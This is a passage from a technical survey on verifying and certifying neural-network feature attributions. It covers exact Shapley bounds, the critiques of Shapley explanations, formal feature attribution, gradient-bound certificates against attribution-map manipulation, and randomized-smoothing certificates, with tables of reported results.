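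The method may not handle every set of 64 features. Bound propagation showed that $v$ was constant across many combinations, probably in large part because of the black background. MNIST normally stores black as 0, so an all-black patch is identical to its baseline and can't change the output. The run took 512 rounds of at most 4,096 splits, or about 2<sup>21</sup> in total. This is roughly the number of combinations of 21 patches, and 21 is a plausible count of the patches that contain part of the digit.

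Tabular data shows the limits more clearly. The table shows median times over ten test inputs, with a background dataset of 100 records and a time limit of 600 seconds. "Within 10%" means every interval extends at most 10% of the network's output on either side of its midpoint.

| Dataset | Features | Within 10% (s) | Within 1% (s) | Exact (s) | Listing all combinations (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
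| Obesity | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| German | 20 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 9 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 17 | 20 | 25 | out of memory |
| Default | 23 | 127 | 132 | 133 | out of memory |
| Auto | 25 | 81 | 213 | 316 | out of memory |
| Steel | 27 | 37 | 322 | – | out of memory |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 49 | 322 | – | out of memory |
| Annealing | 38 | 269 | – | – | out of memory |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 | – | – | out of memory |

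Listing the combinations is faster for up to 20 features. VeriSHAP extends exact computation to 25 features, or 2<sup>25</sup> combinations, and gives useful intervals beyond that.

"Within 10%" is weaker than it sounds, because it means 10% of the network's output, not 10% of the Shapley value. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would contribute less than 2% of it, and an interval of ±10% would not show whether the contribution was positive. On one Sonar input, running for 400 seconds narrowed the intervals to ±1.13%.

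The method failed on three datasets: HepatitisC (28 features), LungCancer (56) and Online News (58). Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since HepatitisC has fewer than half as many features as Sonar and its network has only two hidden layers of eight neurons. The width of the first intervals is a much better guide. On a logarithmic scale, it had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of branches needed to get within 10%, so a user can tell early when the method is likely to fail.

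Tighter bounds on each branch don't always give tighter bounds on the Shapley values in a fixed time. α-CROWN gave the tightest branch bounds, but it was slower than a mix of interval bounds and CROWN. After 400 seconds on one Steel input, the bounds on the Shapley values were ±1.52% with the mix, ±1.95% with α-CROWN and ±17.7% with interval bounds alone. The activation function also affects the running time. On Mushroom, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a network of the same size with tanh, which has no linear pieces.

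Most people will still use an estimator. KernelSHAP, the best known, fits a weighted linear regression to the network's outputs on sampled combinations. At the largest sample size that fitted in memory, one KernelSHAP run on Auto took about 3.5 seconds, against 316 seconds for VeriSHAP's exact values. A single run doesn't show how large its error might be, so Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times to measure the spread. This took 351 seconds, and the largest errors were still bigger than VeriSHAP's. TreeMSR, a newer estimator, did no better within the same memory. A user who wants only a rough idea of the spread could manage with ten runs.

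Exact values also let researchers measure the estimators' errors on networks with more features than before. LeverageSHAP, which chooses its samples more carefully, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, as earlier tests on fewer features had suggested. TreeMSR's accuracy varied a lot across datasets, which tests on tree-based models had not clearly shown.

### The case against exact Shapley values

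Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above the relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two binary inputs:

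| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ guarantees this output whatever $x_2$ does, and fixing $x_2$ doesn't, so $\{x_1\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set. Now let $v(S)$ be the average output over all values of the absent features. This gives 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed, 1.25 with $x_2$ fixed and 1 with both. The Shapley values are

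$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

The feature that determines the output has a Shapley value of zero, and the irrelevant feature receives all the attribution. This happens because adding the first feature raises the average output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other.

A fixed baseline doesn't solve this. With a baseline of (0, 0), the same model gives 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first. VeriSHAP would prove these numbers correct. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports early experiments in which baselines seemed to make the problem worse.

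Classifiers have the same problem. Suppose a classifier with four binary inputs outputs 1 if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly one of the other three is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 0, and the values of the first three features guarantee that output, so $x_4$ is irrelevant. Yet $x_4$ has the largest absolute Shapley value, at 0.17, while each of the others has −0.12. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for any number of features greater than or equal to four.

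*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) measured how often Shapley values misrank features across all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four binary features. In 62% of the classifiers, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. Counted over all inputs to all classifiers, this happened in 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in 0.16%. These rates are weak evidence about trained networks because they come from enumerating every possible truth table. However, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found misleading rankings on several small benchmark datasets, including one built from a multiplexer circuit.

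### Replies to the objection

The obvious reply is that the two methods measure different things. In the two-input model, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and a positive score for $x_2$ correctly reflects this increase. In the four-input classifier, setting $x_4$ to 1 makes an output of 1 possible, while setting it to 0 rules it out, so it's fair to say that $x_4$ pushes the output towards 1. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this use of the sign because, starting from (1, 1, 1, 1), $x_4$ isn't needed either to keep the prediction or to change it, which is also true.

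The critics also cite a claim in an early paper on Shapley explanations that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. Shapley's axioms guarantee zero only for a feature that never changes $v$, and $x_2$ does change it when $x_1$ is absent, so the axioms hold in the counterexample. The objection is strongest against the common misreading of "no influence" as "irrelevant to this prediction".

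*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a Lipschitz-continuous function of two real inputs in which the input that determines the output again gets a score of zero, while the other input gets a nonzero score. This example answers the possible objection that the counterexamples are artificial tables with sudden jumps.

The field hasn't settled the matter. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejected *A Refutation* in 2023, while *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and say they aim only to compute a widely used score correctly, not to defend the axioms behind Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems raise a separate doubt about what such scores reveal about the model's behaviour near the input.

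### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function, so they replace it and keep Shapley's formula. Their main proposal sets $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ is sufficient for the prediction and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise. A feature's score is the probability that adding it makes the set sufficient when features are added in random order. They prove that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-input model, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. In the four-input classifier, the first three features get ⅓ each and $x_4$ gets 0.

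A milder correction defines $v(S)$ as the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in $S$ keep their values. This is easy to add to existing software. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. But with only two classes, the change at most reverses the signs of the scores, so the four-input counterexample still applies.

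The main proposed correction to Shapley values makes them harder to compute. For certain Boolean circuits, computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, while ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues describe nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores by sampling feature orders. For complex models, nuSHAP treats a set of features as sufficient if it finds no counterexample in a fixed list of data points, so its scores come without a proof for other inputs.

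They compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP with a measure that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings). The average was 0.00 for a convolutional network on MNIST, 0.37 on census data and 0.84 on the iris flower dataset. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation. That is too strong for the smaller datasets, although any two rankings of iris's four features will overlap. A low overlap also doesn't show by itself which ranking is better.

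VeriSHAP's branches could in principle give proved bounds on the corrected scores. If a branch's included features are already sufficient, $v = 1$ for every combination in it. If all the features it doesn't exclude are together insufficient, $v = 0$ for every combination. A complete verifier can check both conditions, and the branch weights stay the same. Boetius and colleagues leave such alternative value functions to future work.

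### Formal feature attribution

Yu and colleagues' formal feature attribution scores a feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it, instead of using Shapley's formula. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* points out that this share and its weighted version, in which smaller sets count for more, match two measures of voting power, the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices respectively. Features correspond to voters, and sufficient sets correspond to coalitions with enough votes to win.

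The four-pixel example shows how much the choice of score matters. One strong pixel can lower the margin by 0.3, and three weak ones can lower it by 0.1 each. For the ordinary Shapley values, the baseline sets every pixel to its most damaging value.

| Score | Strong pixel | Each weak pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value of the margin | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Corrected Shapley value | 3/4 | 1/12 |
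| Formal feature attribution | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted formal feature attribution | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Only the ordinary Shapley value and the weighted attribution keep the true ratio of three to one. The corrected value gives a ratio of nine to one, because the strong pixel determines the prediction unless it is added last.

Counting sets also makes the score sensitive to features that can stand in for each other. Suppose feature 1 alone fixes a prediction, and so does feature 2 together with any one of ten similar pixels. Feature 1 is in only one of the eleven minimal sets, so it scores 0.09, while feature 2 is in the other ten and scores 0.91. Yet feature 1 has the higher corrected Shapley value, 0.51 compared with 0.42. This could easily distort scores for images, where interchangeable pixels are common.

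Algorithms find the minimal sufficient sets by using the fact that every sufficient set contains at least one feature from every contrastive set. The search picks a minimal set of features that includes at least one from each contrastive set found so far, and a complete verifier checks whether this set is sufficient. If it is, it is a new minimal sufficient set. If not, the counterexample gives another contrastive set, and the search repeats.

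VeriSHAP's intervals are correct no matter when the user stops the computation. A share computed from only some of the minimal sets is not guaranteed to be correct, because the number of missing sets and the features they contain are unknown. A partial search does prove that every feature in a set it has found scores above zero.

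## Proving that the attribution map itself does not change

Two images that look the same and get the same prediction can have very different attribution maps. For gradient-based maps, this is because the network's gradient can change sharply while its output barely changes. A verifier can bound the gradient over a perturbation set much as it bounds the output, and those bounds limit how far the map can change. So far, this has given useful guarantees mainly for small networks trained to keep their gradients stable.

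### Redrawing a map without changing the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes of at most ε per pixel that alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tried lowering the scores of the top pixels, moving the map's centre of mass, and concentrating the scores in a chosen region. A ReLU network's gradient is constant on each linear piece, so the gradient's own derivative is zero there and cannot guide the search. They therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, in a copy of the network, ran the search on that copy, and tested the resulting images on the original.

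On 512 ImageNet photographs, random noise that moved each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. This was true of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards from the output relative to a reference input. This figure overstates the effect of noise, because the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. The deliberate attacks changed the maps much more, and the centre-of-mass attack moved the highlighted area to a different part of the image. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

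Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map match a picture of their choice. Their attack uses gradient descent to find an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the attribution map, $h^t$ is the target map, $g$ is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two goals. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six attribution methods, using the map of another random photograph as the target. The maps closely matched their targets, every predicted class stayed the same, and the output typically moved by about 0.001.

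The problem has persisted. *eXIAA* (2025) changed saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP on ImageNet while changing the network's confidence by less than 5% on average, except at the strongest settings. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extended such attacks to models that combine images and text. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) ran a targeted attack on 100 pairs of ImageNet images and found its own attribution method harder to manipulate than five older ones.

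Sarpong and Commey trace the weakness to the piecewise linear output of ReLU networks. The gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the boundary between pieces, even though the output stays continuous.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the fragility of these maps to the number of inputs. In a model of the form $g(w \cdot x)$, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes $w \cdot x$ by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, which grows with the number of inputs. But this model's gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so each pixel's share of the total, which their experiments compare, never changes. The shares can change only if the model has at least two neurons with different weights.

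### Bounding the gradient over the whole set

A ReLU network's gradient depends on the input only through which neurons are active. Let $s_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is active and 0 if it is inactive. In the example network, the chain rule gives the gradient of the margin as

$$\nabla m = s_1\,(2, 1) - s_2\,(2, 0) = (2s_1 - 2s_2,\; s_1).$$

To bound this over a perturbation set, a verifier first propagates intervals forward to find which neurons can switch. It then applies the chain rule backwards, using the known value of $s_i$ for each neuron that cannot switch and the interval $[0, 1]$ for each one that can.

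At ε = 0.5, both neurons are always active, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$ everywhere. The same argument works for every ε below 1. The predicted class is guaranteed to stay the same only for ε below 0.3, so at ε = 0.5 it can change even though the attribution map provably does not.

At ε = 1.5, both neurons can switch, and the backward pass gives $[-2, 2]$ for the first entry of the gradient and $[0, 1]$ for the second. The gradient reaches both ends of the first interval. It is $(2, 1)$ at the input $(-0.25, 2)$ and $(-2, 0)$ at $(0.1, -0.5)$. At both of these points $x_1$ has the larger gradient in magnitude, while at the original input $x_2$ does, so no verifier could certify the ranking, however tight its bounds.

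An attack on a map counts only if the prediction stays the same, which rules out part of this range. Wherever the network predicts class 1, that class's score exceeds 0.7, so the first neuron is active and the first entry of the gradient lies in $[0, 2]$. The ranking can still change, because the network predicts class 1 at $(-0.25, 2)$.

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, turned this procedure into a certificate. They call an explanation δ-robust if, for each feature $i$, the largest and smallest values of the gradient over the set differ by at most $\delta_i$. To rule out a targeted attack, they check that even the closest point in the box of possible gradients is too far from the attacker's target. The computation takes about as much work as running the network four times. The method can also let the network's weights vary, which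 covers small tampering with the model.

Their bounds are sound but loose, because the backward pass multiplies intervals at each layer and the errors build up in a deep network. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reduces this error by using linear bounds in the backward pass too. Suppose the gradient arriving at an uncertain neuron lies between −1.5 and 1.5. If it is 1, the gradient that passes through lies between 0 and 1. An older method, RecurJac, uses the interval $[-1.5, 1.5]$ whatever the arriving gradient is, while the linear bounds give $[-0.25, 1.25]$. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. Their method can also split uncertain neurons into cases, as branch and bound does for outputs.

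The results are reported as local Lipschitz constants, each being the largest possible sum of the gradient's absolute entries over all inputs in the set and all classes. This constant limits how fast the output can change, but not how fast the gradient can. It does limit the total difference between two gradients, since if the absolute entries of each sum to at most $L$, the gradients can differ by at most $2L$ in total. The method also computes separate bounds on each entry, which are more useful for certifying a map.

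| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, six layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | not run |
| TinyImageNet, six layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | not run |

These are large improvements, but a constant of a million has little practical value. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, it would allow a change of 1/255 in every pixel to move a class score by about 4,000.

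### From a steady gradient to a proven direction

Bounds on a gradient can prove the direction of a feature's effect as well as the stability of its attribution. If the derivative with respect to a feature is positive throughout the set, raising that feature within the set always raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems show that users can't generally infer this direction from SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

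Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts high income from census data. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its full range, held the others fixed and bounded the derivative. They proved that the score always rises with hours worked for 98 people, with education for 58 and with age for 40. For capital gains and losses, they proved this for only 5 and 7 people. In the remaining cases, either the score falls somewhere or the bounds were too loose to tell.

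### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline by its average gradient along the line to the input. If the gradient bounds hold along every line from the baseline to a perturbed input, they also hold for the average, so multiplying them by the range of distances bounds the scores. For the example network at ε = 0.5 with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, both neurons are active along all these lines, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores its own value, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The ranking is certain, but the score for $x_2$ moves by up to 0.5 even though the gradient never changes.

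If a method's scores add up to the difference between the network's output and a fixed baseline output, its attribution map must change whenever the output does. For example, if a perturbation changes the output by 0.5, the sum of the scores must also change by 0.5.

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, avoid interval propagation. They treat the attribution as a linear function near the input, so that a perturbation of length at most ε changes it by at most

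$$\xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the attribution's own derivative at the original input. If the limit is ε per pixel instead, their simplest bound is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger for $d$ pixels. None of more than 10 million attacks exceeded their bounds.

This is good evidence for small perturbations, but the bounds are proofs only if the attribution is linear over the whole set. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero, which would make the bound zero for a plain gradient map, so Wang and Kong replace each ReLU with softplus, $\log(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$. In the example network with β = 10 and ε = 1.5, the bound on the margin's gradient is then about 10<sup>−7</sup>. Yet the gradient changes by about 2 at $(-0.3, 1.5)$, which is within this distance and has the same predicted class. The bound misses this change because the derivative at the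 original input contains almost no information about a kink further away.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) presents a newer variant that spreads each change in output along the path over the features, with weights proportional to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$. Larger values of τ make the weights more equal. Their theorem splits the change in the map into a part from the network's response and a part from the shifting weights, and the bound on the second part shrinks as τ grows. The theorem assumes that the gradient has no jumps, ignores second-order terms and uses constants that Myana and colleagues call generally intractable for deep networks. It therefore explains why the method should be steadier but doesn't certify any particular map.

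In their experiments, the method was about 47 times as stable as the next-best one on average, and it did about equally well on tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their scores. However, equal weights can hide differences that an attribution should show. In the example network, with the same baseline and their recommended τ = 3, $x_1$ gets 0.42 and $x_2$ gets 0.58, although $x_1$ has no effect on the margin anywhere along the path. A much smaller τ would fix this, so users need to match τ to the size of their network's gradients.

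### Lipschitz bounds for LIME, SHAP and other removal-based methods

Methods that remove features average many outputs, so their stability depends on the output's Lipschitz constant and not on the gradient's. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, bound the change in two steps. If the network is $L$-Lipschitz and absent features take a fixed baseline or values from the data, then the output for any subset of features is also $L$-Lipschitz. The scores are weighted sums of these outputs, so the weights determine how much the change can grow. For Shapley values of $d$ features, the result is

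$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\, L\, \lVert x' - x \rVert_2.$$

Removing one feature at a time gives the same factor, while RISE gives $\sqrt{d}$. The factor for LIME depends on its settings, but the usual defaults bring it close to that of one of the simpler methods.

The bound is easy to apply but very loose. The margin of the example network has a global Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{5}$, so at the furthest corner of the ε = 0.5 box the bound allows the two Shapley values to move by 4.47. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, they move by at most 0.5. On MNIST the factor $2\sqrt{d}$ is 56, and the Lipschitz bound it multiplies may itself be far too high. The bound is more useful for comparing methods and for showing that a smoother network gives steadier scores, which Lin and colleagues' experiments support.

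Their analysis also covers changes to the model. Earlier researchers had trained discriminatory models whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. The deception works because both methods usually test the model on unrealistic inputs, where an attacker can make it behave differently. Filling in absent features with values that fit the known ones prevents this, since two models that agree on all realistic inputs then get the same attribution scores.

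The drawback is a weaker guarantee against changes to the input. The constant $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the absent features shifts as the known ones change. $M$ is zero if the features are independent, but it can be large if one feature is nearly a combination of the others.

### Steadier maps, with and without proof

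The fix that needs the least computation, from Dombrowski and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and computes the map from a copy in which softplus, with β around 1, replaces ReLU. They prove that the direction of this copy's gradient changes by at most a constant times β times the distance moved along a surface of equal output. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass, while averaging gradients over random noise takes 10 to 50 of each.

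The drawback is that the map now describes the smoothed copy instead of the real network. In the example network, smoothing with β = 1 changes the margin's gradient at the original input from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.14, 0.95)$. Between the original input and the input $(-0.25, 2)$, the gradient's first entry changes by only 0.74 in the copy, compared with 2 in the real network.

Training can make the network itself smoother. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the change in a ReLU network's gradient between two inputs depends on the size of the weights and the number of kinks between them, so penalising large weights helps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network, but its stability bound for Integrated Gradients covers only a one-layer model. Other methods penalise curvature directly, which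 *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) found to be about four times as slow as ordinary training.

Mehrpanah and colleagues get a similar effect with almost no extra computation by raising the learning rate. Training with large steps tends to settle where the loss is flat with respect to the weights, and they argue that this also makes the loss flatter with respect to the input. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, a higher learning rate made gradient maps harder to attack for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Their proof makes several idealised assumptions and concerns the average over training runs, so it gives no guarantee for a particular image.

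The benefit often doesn't extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. These weights add up to 1, and the more sharply a layer can concentrate them, the further an attacker can move them. A higher learning rate allows sharper concentration and so can make attention maps less stable. Replacing normalised attention with an unnormalised version restored the benefit.

Of these approaches, only certified training is designed to produce a proof for each input. Wicker and colleagues add the sum of the $\delta_i$ to the training loss, so the network learns to have narrow gradient bounds. The penalty is zero only if the gradient is constant over the perturbation set, which means the network is linear there.

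For a fully connected MNIST network, they proved that no image of any kind could produce an attribution map close to any of 20 targets that highlight a patch near a corner. Their test for untargeted attacks accepts a worst-case gradient up to twice as long as the original, so even a gradient that reversed direction would pass if its length stayed the same.

Training for the guarantee lowers accuracy. On MNIST, each increase of 0.01 in the training radius lowered accuracy by about 2%. Accuracy fell by 3% on chest X-rays, 5% on skin images and 20% on blood cells. On the X-rays, an ordinary network also resisted the attacks well, but the method could not certify its maps. Either the attacks missed perturbations that would change the maps, or the bounds were too loose. The largest networks had just over half a million parameters, and the method doesn't yet handle pooling or batch normalisation,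 which are common in image models.

### Should a map be stable?

An attribution map that changes between images that look identical is hard to act on. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. An attacker could also alter the map to hide the features that drove a decision, and nobody would notice from the prediction alone.

But Ghorbani and colleagues also point out that the attribution methods aren't broken. The maps differ because the network responds differently at the two images, and the gradient correctly measures its sensitivity at each. In the example network, raising $x_1$ doesn't change the margin at $(1, 1)$ but increases it at a rate of 2 at $(-0.25, 2)$, so a map that still gave $x_1$ a score of zero at the second point would be stable but wrong.

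A map that never changes is perfectly stable but useless, and requiring the scores to add up to the change in output doesn't rule out useless maps. With an extremely large τ, Myana and colleagues' method divides that change equally among all the features. The map then meets the requirement and is as stable as the output allows, but it doesn't distinguish between features.

Stability is more valuable when it comes from the network than when it is imposed on the map. Wicker and colleagues trained biased models by altering the labels in two financial datasets, then measured how much of the gradient fell on the sensitive feature. The gradients revealed the bias much more clearly in the models with certified training than in the others.

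When retraining isn't possible, it is better to report the range of the gradient than to smooth it into a single steady map. For the example network at ε = 1.5, the range is $[-2, 2]$ for $x_1$ and $[0, 1]$ for $x_2$. A user can see from these ranges that raising $x_2$ never lowers the margin, while the effect of $x_1$ depends on where the input lies in the perturbation set.

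## Using random sampling when verification costs too much

Sampling only requires running the network, so it works on image classifiers and language models that are far too large to verify. A random sample can't rule out a counterexample in an ordinary network, but it can estimate an average over random changes to the input. This average changes slowly enough as the input changes that an estimate at one input also bounds the average at every nearby input.

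### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new model, called the smoothed classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, run the original classifier on many noisy copies, and predict the class it returns most often.

The vote changes slowly because two nearby inputs have almost the same noisy copies. Moving the input by a distance $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noise by $r$, and if $r$ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies get class $c$. Cohen and colleagues show that this share falls fastest if the original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then it is still

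$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share stays above one half, so class $c$ keeps winning, for every move shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This argument assumes nothing about the network's architecture or weights.

With σ = 0.25, the example network assigns class 1 to 88.5% of the noisy copies of (1, 1). The certified radius is $0.25 \times 1.2 = 0.30$, which equals the $\ell_2$ distance to the original network's nearest counterexample. The two match because the network's boundary is almost flat where most of the noisy copies fall, and smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier.

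With σ = 2, the original network predicts class 1 on only 45% of the copies. The smoothed classifier therefore predicts class 2 at (1, 1) and certifies that prediction, although the original network predicts class 1 there. The certificate is correct but applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who relies on it has to deploy that classifier.

The confidence level enters because nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a real network. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an estimate. For the average of $n$ independent draws of a quantity between 0 and 1,

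$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{average} - \text{true mean}| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

If class 1 wins on 885 of 1,000 noisy copies, then $p$ is at least 0.83 with 99% confidence, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24. With 100,000 copies and the same share of wins, the radius is 0.29. There is a 1% chance that the sample is misleading. EVA's ImageNet version also relies on sampling, in the network's early layers, but has no such limit on the error.

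Cohen and colleagues trained smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, and their results show how much accuracy a larger radius costs.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Noise σ | Accuracy (%) | Correct and certified at this radius (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

A radius of 1.0 is small. It allows 1,000 pixels to change by 8 brightness levels out of 255, or all 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 photograph to change by two thirds of a level each.

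### Certified overlap of the top pixels

The same argument applies to any bounded quantity, including an attribution score. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, used it to certify attribution maps. They start from SmoothGrad, a popular method that averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a move of length ρ can lower one pixel's averaged score and raise another's. A pixel with score $a$ therefore stays at least level with a pixel with score $b$ throughout the ball if

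$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(a) - 2\rho/\sigma\big) \ge b.$$

Levine and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about the $K$ highest-scoring pixels. Suppose $K$ is 100 and we want to prove that at least 80 of the top 100 stay there. If fewer than 80 stayed, at least 21 new pixels would enter the top 100, and at least one of them would originally have ranked 121st or lower. That pixel would also have to overtake one of the original top 80. So it's enough to certify that the 80th pixel's score stays above the 120th's.

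Sampling error is a serious obstacle. With SmoothGrad's usual 50 noisy copies, the scores could be off by as much as 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the certificate useless. This bound holds for all 150,528 values at once with 95% confidence. The bound for a single value would be 0.19. Covering all of them only about doubles it, because the bound depends on the number of values only through its logarithm. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the error to 0.031.

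Ordinary SmoothGrad gave almost no certified overlap. To address this, Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the highest-scoring fraction of pixels in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging, so a pixel's final score is the share of maps in which it is marked 1. If each map marks 50 pixels, the scores add up to 50, so fewer than 100 pixels can score above one half. A pixel that ranks in the top 50 in at least half the maps is therefore in the top 100 of the average, and with enough samples it stays there under very small perturbations.

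This gave useful certificates for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but at a radius of only 0.03. A perturbation of that size can change 58 of the 150,528 colour values by one brightness level each. The noise in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments moved every value by 8 levels, a distance of about 12, or 400 times that radius. In attack experiments on CIFAR-10 with larger perturbations, the sparsified maps were more robust than SmoothGrad's, and Levine and colleagues suspect that their certificate is loose for perturbations of that size.

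The certificate also compares the sampled map of the original image with the exact average map of the altered image. A user who samples both maps should also allow for sampling error in the second.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether a network trained to keep its predictions steady has steadier maps. On MNIST, adversarial training of the classifier raised the average overlap under attack only from 57.3% to 58.5%. Training directly against attacks on the map raised the overlap above 80% but provided no certificate.

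Smoothing doesn't necessarily make an attribution map worse at locating the relevant object. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), Wang and Kong averaged Integrated Gradients over a ball instead of Gaussian noise. On grids of images from different classes, they measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the correct image. The score was 0.409 with smoothing and 0.402 without.

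### A certified label for each pixel

A certified overlap of 80% doesn't identify which pixels are reliable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify pixels individually by treating the attribution map as a segmentation, in which every pixel belongs to a class. The method works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image, compute its attribution map, and label the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
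2. Repeat this for $n$ noisy copies and count the labels of each pixel.
3. Give a pixel a certified label if, at the chosen confidence, that label's true share exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise mark the pixel "abstain".

Every certified label holds for all perturbations with $\ell_2$ length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. It is the label the pixel gets in most of the noisy maps, so the pixel can still have a different label in the original map.

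In the example network with σ = 0.5, feature 2 has the larger gradient in about 98% of noisy copies. With τ = 0.75 and one feature marked important, feature 2 keeps that label within a radius of 0.34. Raising τ to 0.95 would extend the radius to 0.82, but confirming that the share exceeds 95% takes more samples.

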